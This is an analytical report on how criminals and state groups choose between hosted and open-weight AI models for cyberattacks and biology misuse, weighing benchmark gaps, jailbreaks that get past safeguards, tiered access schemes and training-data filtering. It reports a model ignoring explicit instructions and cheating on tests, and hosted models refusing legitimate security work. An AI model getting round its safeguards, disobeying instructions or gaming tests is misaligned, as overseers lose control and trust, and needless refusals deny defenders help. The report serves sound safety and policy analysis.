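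The same edition describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google is highly confident that the criminals used an AI model to help find and exploit the flaw, but doesn't believe the model was Gemini. Google doesn't identify the model, so the case doesn't show whether the criminals preferred a restricted or an unrestricted one.

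Some malware sends requests to a model while it runs, which makes the trade-off between the two kinds of model unusually clear. Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that if the malware depends on a hosted model, the provider can disable it by cutting off its access. A university prototype avoided this by putting an open-weight model on the victim's computer, but each infection then required an 11-gigabyte download, which a victim could easily notice. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that many criminals will adopt either approach.

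By November 2026, Google was reporting that attackers increasingly used groups of AI agents that work with little supervision. This could make attackers care more about both how capable a model is and whether it refuses, since bad planning or a single refusal can end a long attack.

### Different crimes need different things

For people who make sexual images of others without their consent, a model's refusals matter far more than its general ability, because an image tool doesn't need to reason well to produce a convincing fake. Ciancaglini and Sancho report that free or cheap apps can make these fakes from an ordinary social media photo, and that such tools have also made it easier to create child sexual abuse material.

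Even so, many people use a mainstream service for this if it lets them. Common Sense Media (2026) reports that sexually suggestive or undressing requests to Grok averaged nearly 6,700 an hour around the start of 2026. Some of these requests may have been legal or involved willing adults, but 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) describes people making nearly nude images of women and girls without their consent. Casual users seem to choose whatever is convenient, so firmer refusals on a popular service would probably stop many of them. Someone who deliberately makes images of child abuse has a much stronger reason to avoid a provider's logs, and is more likely to use a model that no company can monitor.

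Refusal training does little to hinder fraudsters, who mostly need fluent, believable messages in large numbers. Many of these messages look like ordinary business or personal emails, so a hosted model is unlikely to refuse to write them, and a weaker model can write them well enough. Rapid7 found that most buyers of FraudGPT, a chatbot sold for fraud, use it to speed up routine work such as writing scam scripts rather than to create complex malware. Price and uninterrupted service probably matter more to them than top ability or a complete absence of refusals. ReliaQuest saw a chatbot sold under the well-known criminal name WormGPT for $15 or $50 a month, depending on the subscription.

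Talos found that beginner malware writers could produce programs that technically worked but couldn't improve them much, while experts built highly effective tools. An unrestricted model may therefore be good enough for an expert, while a beginner, who needs the model to do nearly everything, would gain more from a stronger one. Being pushed towards a weaker model, like the jailbreak tax, probably burdens beginners most.

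Check Point Research cites a test in which an open-source security project asked models to write code demonstrating software flaws. Commercial models consistently produced code that compiled, at about $0.03 per flaw, while the output of locally run models was "often broken". The commercial models included GPT-4, which was old by 2026, so the test may not reflect the gap between newer models.

State-backed groups have the widest choice of models because they can pay for hardware and specialists, yet many have used hosted ones. Google's May report describes groups linked to China and North Korea using AI to look for vulnerabilities, including one that sent thousands of repetitive requests. Ciancaglini and Sancho discuss Anthropic's disclosure that a group with suspected ties to China had used Claude in an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure. They caution that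 such operations don't show what ordinary criminals want or can do.

Russia's APT28, a hacking group that may work closely with the Russian army, instead used malware that sent requests to an open-weight model on Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). This avoided the major AI companies, but the group still depended on a provider's computers to run the model.

A state group that ran all its AI on its own machines would not appear in any AI company's report. The known cases therefore show that some states consider hosted models useful enough to risk being watched by a foreign company, but not that states generally prefer them. A well-funded group can avoid that risk by running the largest open-weight models itself, and what it gives up depends mainly on how far those models trail the best hosted ones.

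## How much capability does an attacker give up by using an open-weight model?

In June 2026, the best open-weight model was about four to seven months behind the best hosted models at hacking. That gap mattered a lot, because hosted models had just become far better at turning software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August, then closed much of the gap. Researchers have tested other kinds of misuse less, and there is little public evidence so far that better open-weight models have led to serious attacks.

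### Why the gap matters and how researchers measure it

In the earlier formulas, refusals on a hosted model can take away at most V − A from an attacker, where V is the model's value to the attacker without safeguards and A is the value of the attacker's best alternative. When that alternative is an open-weight model, V − A is the gap in value between the two models, so refusals can achieve less as the gap narrows.

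Researchers measure the gap between open-weight and hosted models as a difference in test scores or as a lag in months. To find the lag, they look for an earlier hosted model that scored about as well as the open-weight one and count the months between the two releases.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, first combines many tests into one scale. If one model is d points above another, its odds of solving a task are

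10^(d/400)

times as high. Suppose the weaker model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, which is odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91% of them.

How much capability an attacker loses to a given lag depends on how fast hosted models are improving. If hosted models double their success rate in four months, an attacker using an open-weight model four months behind succeeds half as often, but the same lag hardly matters if hosted models barely improve in that time.

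### GLM-5.2 in June 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst with no security background to ones that usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hosted models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

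The lag was longer on a simulated attack against a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stop making progress either from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble keeping to a long plan.

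AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shrunk. The lag may have been slightly shorter than these tests show, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and got a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. The difference in scores depended heavily on the type of work.

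| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

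On these figures, an attacker who only needs answers to science questions gives up almost nothing by using GLM-5.2, but one who needs a model to do long technical work gives up around half of what the best models offer. The science and mathematics tests may understate the difference, because scores close to 100% leave little room for a better model to score higher.

PortBench is also a private test, so models are unlikely to have seen its problems in training. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test. An attacker who chose a model by its published scores could easily overestimate it.

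Open-weight models were much cheaper, which partly makes up for their lower ability. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts wouldn't help if they all stalled at the same step.

### What a few months can be worth

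ExploitBench shows why even a short lag can seriously handicap an attacker. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 since-repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. A program then checks for 16 achievements. The easiest include crashing V8, and the hardest is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like inside V8. The percentage score gives credit for partial progress.

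Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model in the last column of the table, achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws in at least one of its six attempts at each. None of the other models achieved this on any flaw under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, a separate test with 898 flaws in widely used software, Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw 157 times and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times.

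GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 in other hacking tests. If the same was true on ExploitGym, an attacker using GLM-5.2 in June would have been about a tenth as successful as someone with unrestricted use of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only two months earlier.

Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software, so few attackers could have used it. The difference in capability between these two models therefore shows how much controlled access could withhold, rather than how much refusals were withholding from ordinary customers.

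### Kimi K3 in July

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before Moonshot released the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the best American models. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the best American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20.

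The institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. The scores are therefore a good guide to V, the model's value without safeguards, but not to what a member of the public could get from it.

K3 did better on the simulated company network. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models did so in six and seven.

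An average can understate what a persistent attacker could do. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institutes had already given the model a way in. Against a well-defended company, an attacker might not get another attempt after the first failure.

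### GLM-5.3 in August

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of tasks, including finding software flaws. The company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM's score on ExploitBench more than doubled, from 24.4% to 54.4%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was well ahead on that benchmark, with 78.0%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%.

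GLM-5.3 fell further behind Mythos 5 at building attacks when the models had longer to work. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that in a timed test Z.ai ran, GLM-5.3 built 105 working attacks within two hours, compared with 181 for Mythos 5. Within six hours, the totals were 130 and 247. An attacker with a hard target and plenty of time would therefore give up more by using GLM-5.3 than one who needed an attack quickly.

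Anthropic found GLM-5.3 almost equal to the older Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be chance. These rates are much lower than Mythos Preview's 21 flaws out of 41 because they count every attempt separately, while the earlier figure counted a flaw if any of several attempts succeeded.

By this measure, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models of that level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 reached that level about three months later.

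Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues discuss these results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious users can do.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous. Its comparison of safeguards deserves the most caution, because Anthropic chose the attacks and its own product did better. The figures for bypassing safeguards also matter less for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because someone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

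The finding about ability has more support. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, published an assessment on 17 September that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That ranking compares it only with other open-weight models, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code to be more than double its predecessor's.

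The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios involving longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them, much as GLM-5.2 had refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen hosted models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. So the lag again seems longer for extended attacks than for short tasks.

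In a separate Irregular test, researchers planted flaws in open-source programs, and GLM-5.3 used code memorised in training in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorised the correct version of a program can spot a planted flaw by comparison. This wouldn't work on a company's private software, so tests on public code may exaggerate what the model could do to that company. Irregular saw the same behaviour in hosted models, so the comparison between open-weight and hosted models may still be fair.

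GLM-5.3 kept reproducing remembered code even when the researchers had explicitly forbidden it. This is a problem for attackers as well as ordinary users, since an intruder may be caught if their agent ignores an instruction to avoid attracting attention.

### How much refusals on hosted models can still withhold

The ExploitBench scores give a rough idea of how quickly open-weight models improved. For GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the hosted score is the average of the leading American models in the joint test. For GLM-5.3, it is Mythos 5's score in Z.ai's tests.

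| Open-weight model | Its score | Hosted score | Share of the hosted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 24.4% | 76.2% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 32.2% | 76.2% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | 54.4% | 78.0% | 70% |

In the earlier example, the unprotected hosted model was worth 100 to the attacker. If the open-weight alternative were worth these shares of that amount, refusals could reduce the value the attacker gets by at most 68 with GLM-5.2 available, and by at most 30 with GLM-5.3 available.

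The protected hosted model was worth only 30 to that attacker, while GLM-5.3 would be worth 70, so making the hosted model even stricter would not hinder them further. Even if the hosted model answered every malicious request, it would be worth only 65 after the 30% jailbreak tax and the 5 subtracted for effort. With a jailbreak tax of 2%, like that of the best jailbreak Anthropic tested, the hosted model would beat GLM-5.3 only if it eventually answered more than about 77% of malicious requests.

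A model's benchmark score isn't the same as its value to an attacker, though. Kimi K3 scored 42% as high as the hosted model but never achieved full code execution. It would have been useless to an attacker who needed that from this kind of flaw, so refusals could still have withheld everything the hosted model offered. A month later, GLM-5.3 achieved full code execution in about one attempt in eight. When an attack depends on a threshold like this, the open-weight alternative can go from useless to useful in a single release.

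The calculation also leaves out the expense of running the model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, they need about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, and CAISI used data-centre chips to run the similarly built GLM-5.2. A well-funded group can buy or rent such hardware. A beginner is more likely to use a small unrestricted model that runs at home, or to pay a provider to run GLM-5.3, in which case the provider could monitor the requests. Refusals by the best hosted models can therefore still deny beginners a good deal of capability.

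The share will also keep changing, because it falls each time a company releases a better hosted model and rises with each strong open-weight release. Any figure can therefore go out of date in weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat, and cites Kimi K3's failure to achieve full code execution. That was a reasonable reading in July, but Kimi K3's failure is weak evidence about what GLM-5.3 can do.

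An article in Lawfare calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should put more effort into improving security and less into guardrails. The argument is persuasive for any particular ability over several years, because open-weight models have kept catching up, but it underrates the value of a delay. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders who can use the best hosted models fix flaws before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. According to Fasano and colleagues, organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Four months is enough to fix many of these, though not to get every hospital and small business to install the fixes.

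### What defenders gain

Open-weight models also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge about GLM-5.3. A company can use the model to check its own programs without sending the code to anyone else. It doesn't have to worry that a provider will change the model without warning or refuse legitimate security tasks, which Claude models often did. Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to defend itself.

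Price also matters. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says GLM-5.3 could benefit companies that want a cheaper way to scan for hidden bugs, and Z.ai launched a scanning service alongside the model.

GLM-5.3 equals the best hosted models at finding flaws but trails them at turning flaws into attacks. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, because finding flaws is the ability they need most. But both sides use both abilities, since attackers also have to find flaws and security professionals build attacks to show that a flaw is serious.

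Whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably depends on how quickly defenders install patches. ExploitBench gives the model both the flaw and its patch, which is also what an attacker has on the day a software company publishes the patch. If a model can turn the patch into an attack within hours, everyone who updates a week later is exposed in the meantime. A large technology company with its own security team may benefit more than its attackers do, but a town council with old computers may not.

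### Have serious attacks followed?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the main empirical reply to these warnings in October 2026. After more than a month, he saw little public evidence of serious attacks made with GLM-5.3. His observation fits the reconstructed attacks described earlier, none of which investigators linked to GLM-5.3.

Lambert's point is somewhat persuasive because AI can speed up attackers' work as much as it sped up the development of VoidLink. If GLM-5.3 had suddenly made many people capable of serious attacks, some of them would probably have carried one out within a month or two.

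But the absence of reports is weaker evidence about open-weight models than about hosted ones. No provider sees what happens on a private computer, victims may take months to discover a break-in, and investigators can easily miss an AI's role, as they nearly did with VoidLink. An attack made with GLM-5.3 might already be public without anybody knowing which model the attacker used.

Attackers' own limits may partly explain the quiet. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that, before GLM-5.3 came out, researchers were saying that the AI-made exploits they had seen in real use were not very good and that attackers' skill lagged behind their ambition. Even with a model that can build an exploit, an attacker still has to choose a target, get in, avoid detection and turn the access into money.

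Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Because no single task holds most criminals back, Saxe expects the greatest change to come from private AI agents that help with many tasks at once, and thinks models at GLM-5.2's level are already good enough for this. If Saxe is right, a model's score at building exploits is a poor guide to how much capability an attacker gives up, and attackers were already giving up little in June. Examples of criminals who had reorganised their work around such agents would strengthen the case.

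### From test scores to harm in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested directly whether AI models' abilities carry over to the people who use them. In this randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a set of tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI (roughly four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it (roughly five).

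With so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.7 to 2.6 times, so AI could have done anything from moderately reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

The result is still far less dramatic than the scores from computer-based tests, in which novices with a model often performed as well as experts. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, patience and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, and a chatbot can only partly supply these. That is a good reason not to treat a model's score on science questions as a measure of danger.

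It is less clear how far the trial applies to unrestricted models. A refusal helps a novice no more than a useless answer does, so a trial like this measures a model's safeguards together with its ability. It would measure the most a model could help only if the model answered everything. The models tested are also old. If open-weight models trail closed models by about six months overall, those of early 2026 were already as capable as the ones in the trial.

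Safeguards on open-weight models are weaker in biology too. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models that CAISI tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show whether they would help an attacker.

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. An attacker can train an open-weight model further, so testing only the released version may understate the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its threshold for high risk in both fields. In biology, it was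 at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models.

OpenAI had an interest in finding its model safe to release, but it also had the skill and computing power, which most attackers lack, to do the extra training well. The study is better evidence about gpt-oss than about later models. CAISI and AISI tested GLM-5.2 more or less as Z.ai had released it, and Irregular used the official version of GLM-5.3. A skilled group that trained these models further could therefore get more from them than the scores show, which would make the gap for that group smaller than the published one.

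## Can developers burden misuse without burdening everyone else?

Developers can spare many legitimate users the burden by checking who they are, instead of relying on one model to infer everyone's intentions from the wording of a request. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for security work, but it works only for hosted models. For open-weight models, developers can leave dangerous text out of the training data, which deprives attackers of some knowledge and is much harder to undo than refusal training.

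### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which blocks less. This arrangement is generally called tiered access.

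When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may still refuse. With Fable 5.2, released in November, Opus 4.8 still answers flagged cybersecurity requests, but the newer Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

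Suppose an answer from Fable is worth 100 to a user and an answer from Opus is worth 80. If the classifiers flag 5% of requests and Opus answers those instead, the average loss per request is 1, compared with 5 if Fable refused them.

But switching models makes the product harder to judge. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 and that even professionals couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. On the ProgramBench test, the fallback rate was 100%.

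Anthropic has since relaxed the public safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks added no protection.

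### Who can use Mythos

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, first giving Mythos to about 50 organisations. In June it announced it was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The aim was to give the members, which protect important software and infrastructure, "a window of time" to repair flaws before attackers had similar models (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

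Members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that more than 33,000 have so far been rated critical or high severity. The figures come from a survey of a limited number of members, and Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher.

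Under a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic relaxed the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On 6 October it merged the scheme with Glasswing and created three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
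| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are running late | None |

Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews new applicants together with the US government. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier. Approved users may also have some requests blocked by mistake.

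Anthropic tested how well the tiers separate users by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt 50 simulated multi-stage attacks. The public safeguards stopped every attempt at the first request. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that the Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 attempts and four succeeded. The Red Team Access safeguards blocked none, and 34 succeeded, as many as with no safeguards. In this test, the safeguards therefore stopped unverified users without hindering professionals who had Red Team Access.

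No classifier could burden only misuse by looking at requests alone. Suppose 1,000 people want help with building attacks, and 900 are professionals and 100 are criminals. If their requests look alike, a model has to help nearly all of them or nearly none. Suppose a check of identity and work history then turns away 95 of the criminals and 90 of the professionals. The developer can help the other 815 people, only five of whom are criminals. These numbers are invented, and a real check might be much less accurate, but it uses information that a request doesn't contain.

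Biology has a similar arrangement. Anthropic first planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards from Fable 5 for a small number of researchers, while keeping the cybersecurity ones. Organisations can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Virologists and security testers can therefore each get access for their own work without also getting access to the other's field.

### OpenAI's scheme

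OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026 the company introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version of its model for vetted users. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI was shifting from restricting what its models could do towards verifying who could use their most sensitive abilities.

The two companies allow somewhat different things. When OpenAI first described its scheme, it prohibited even trusted users from creating malware or conducting destructive tests. Anthropic's Red Team Access explicitly covers developing attack tools, though it blocks the use of ransomware. If OpenAI's original rules still apply, a professional who needs to imitate a real intruder may therefore get more help from Anthropic.

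OpenAI admits many defenders because it thinks advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long, as it argues in its cybersecurity action plan. GLM-5.3's progress suggests that OpenAI is right. If so, defenders lose part of a temporary advantage every month they can't use the best models.

Both companies also let customers use a powerful model's results without direct access to it. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos scan their code through Claude Security, even if they haven't joined the verification programme. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask Mythos to write an attack. In June OpenAI began letting approved security companies build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

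A hospital can use Claude Security to find flaws in its code without employing anyone who could pass a vetting process. But an attacker could also submit somebody else's code and use the list of flaws. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns, so the protection against misuse depends largely on how well Anthropic enforces that.

SecurityBrief reports OpenAI's claim that its scanning product, Codex Security, has contributed to more than 3,000 repairs of critical and high-severity flaws. That figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's count of 129,000 for Glasswing, which includes flaws of any severity that have been found, whether or not anyone has repaired them.

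### Who gets left out

The main objection to tiered access is that it can turn away professionals, like the 90 in the invented example. Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access, even if their work involves breaking into systems with permission. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit for finding a vulnerability or with a recognised accreditation. Otherwise, its business registration must be at least a year old and it must have at least two testers with professional certificates. A firm that two talented people started last month might not qualify either way.

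Access also depends on nationality and politics. More than 15 countries is still a small share of the world, and the US government helps decide who gets Specialized Access. Soon after Fable 5 came out, the US government also ordered all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. The order, prompted by a jailbreak, cut off even users whom Anthropic had already vetted. The models returned by 1 July with a classifier that blocks that jailbreak more than 99% of the time, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

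Anthropic's best reply is that Defense Access is fairly easy to get. Individuals need a paid plan, a government-issued identity document and an account of their work. The company aims to decide within two days, and anyone it rejects can reapply after seven days. An organisation that qualifies for Defense Access gets it while waiting for a decision on a higher tier. People who don't qualify can still use the public models to review their own code and repair known flaws. Anthropic (2026) announced in October that open-source projects can also get free scans.

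Even two days is too long for a company whose systems are under attack. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 only after American models had declined to help investigate the break-in there. Defense Access covers incident response, but a company has to enrol before it needs the help.

A second objection is that criminals can steal or buy a verified account. The seller mentioned above charged as much as $600 for supposedly verified accounts, which shows there is demand for them. In Anthropic's test, 34 attempts succeeded with the Red Team account and only four with the Defense account, so a stolen Red Team account would have been far more useful to an attacker.

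The security requirements are therefore stricter for Red Team Access. Applicants must confirm that they do background checks, restrict use to devices the organisation controls and use phishing-resistant logins. For Defense Access, the digital keys that let software use the model currently must expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting these keys and will require phishing-resistant logins for Defense Access too.

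An approved employee can still misuse the model. Anthropic keeps records of members' use to look for abuse, though some organisations are exempt from data storage. In the invented example, five criminals passed the check, and monitoring would be the main protection against them.

The hardest objection to answer is that a private company decides who counts as a defender. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A researcher who finds embarrassing flaws in a powerful company's product might worry about depending on another company's approval. Anthropic relies partly on outside evidence, such as professional accreditations and public credit for finding vulnerabilities, which limits how arbitrary its decisions can be. Competition among providers also helps. Letting a government decide would not obviously widen access, given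 what the US government did in June.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Tiered access doesn't restrict the use of a model that people can download, and removing the model's refusals leaves its dangerous knowledge intact. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning such knowledge. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology.

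A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, such as "pathogen". It flagged 8.4% of the documents for the main stage of training and 9.4% of those for a shorter final stage. The strong filter removed all of the flagged documents. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed them to a small classifier, which approved about 47%. So the strong filter probably discarded a lot of harmless science. O'Brien and colleagues say they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

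The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology, which suggests that most users would lose little. These results are weaker evidence about the effect on biologists, the users most likely to need the discarded text.

The team tested what the models had failed to learn with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous biology but aren't dangerous. Always picking the longest answer would get 46% of the original questions right, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. It also ran a version that scores each possible answer separately, without showing the model the list of options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

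The knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even harmless further training quickly undid one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. The same training did not affect the filtered models' scores. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own work is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

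But the further training took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. A well-funded group could train for much longer on more text and would presumably eventually teach the model what the filter had left out, though doing so would be expensive.

Supplying the missing information with the question is also a much easier way to make up for the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. Filtering removes facts about particular viruses but not the general ability to read a scientific text and use the information in it.

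Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using dangerous passages, so the two methods work better together. No combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passages. Training the models on deliberately false biology didn't help either, and often raised their scores.

How much protection remains depends on the attacker. A trained microbiologist knows which papers to look for and can supply them, but a beginner may not know what is missing, which is much of what they wanted the model to tell them. If the right passage is easy to find, the model adds less, because the beginner could have read it without help. But the model could still explain the passage or adapt it to the beginner's equipment, which may be worth more than the facts.

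Filtering therefore separates people by expertise rather than by intention. Any virologist, legitimate or malicious, can supply a missing paper, while a student may be as stuck as a would-be poisoner. The provider of a hosted model could do better. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a model connected to a database of the missing literature, and giving everyone else the same model without the database. A jailbreak can't extract the missing knowledge from that second version because the model never learned it.

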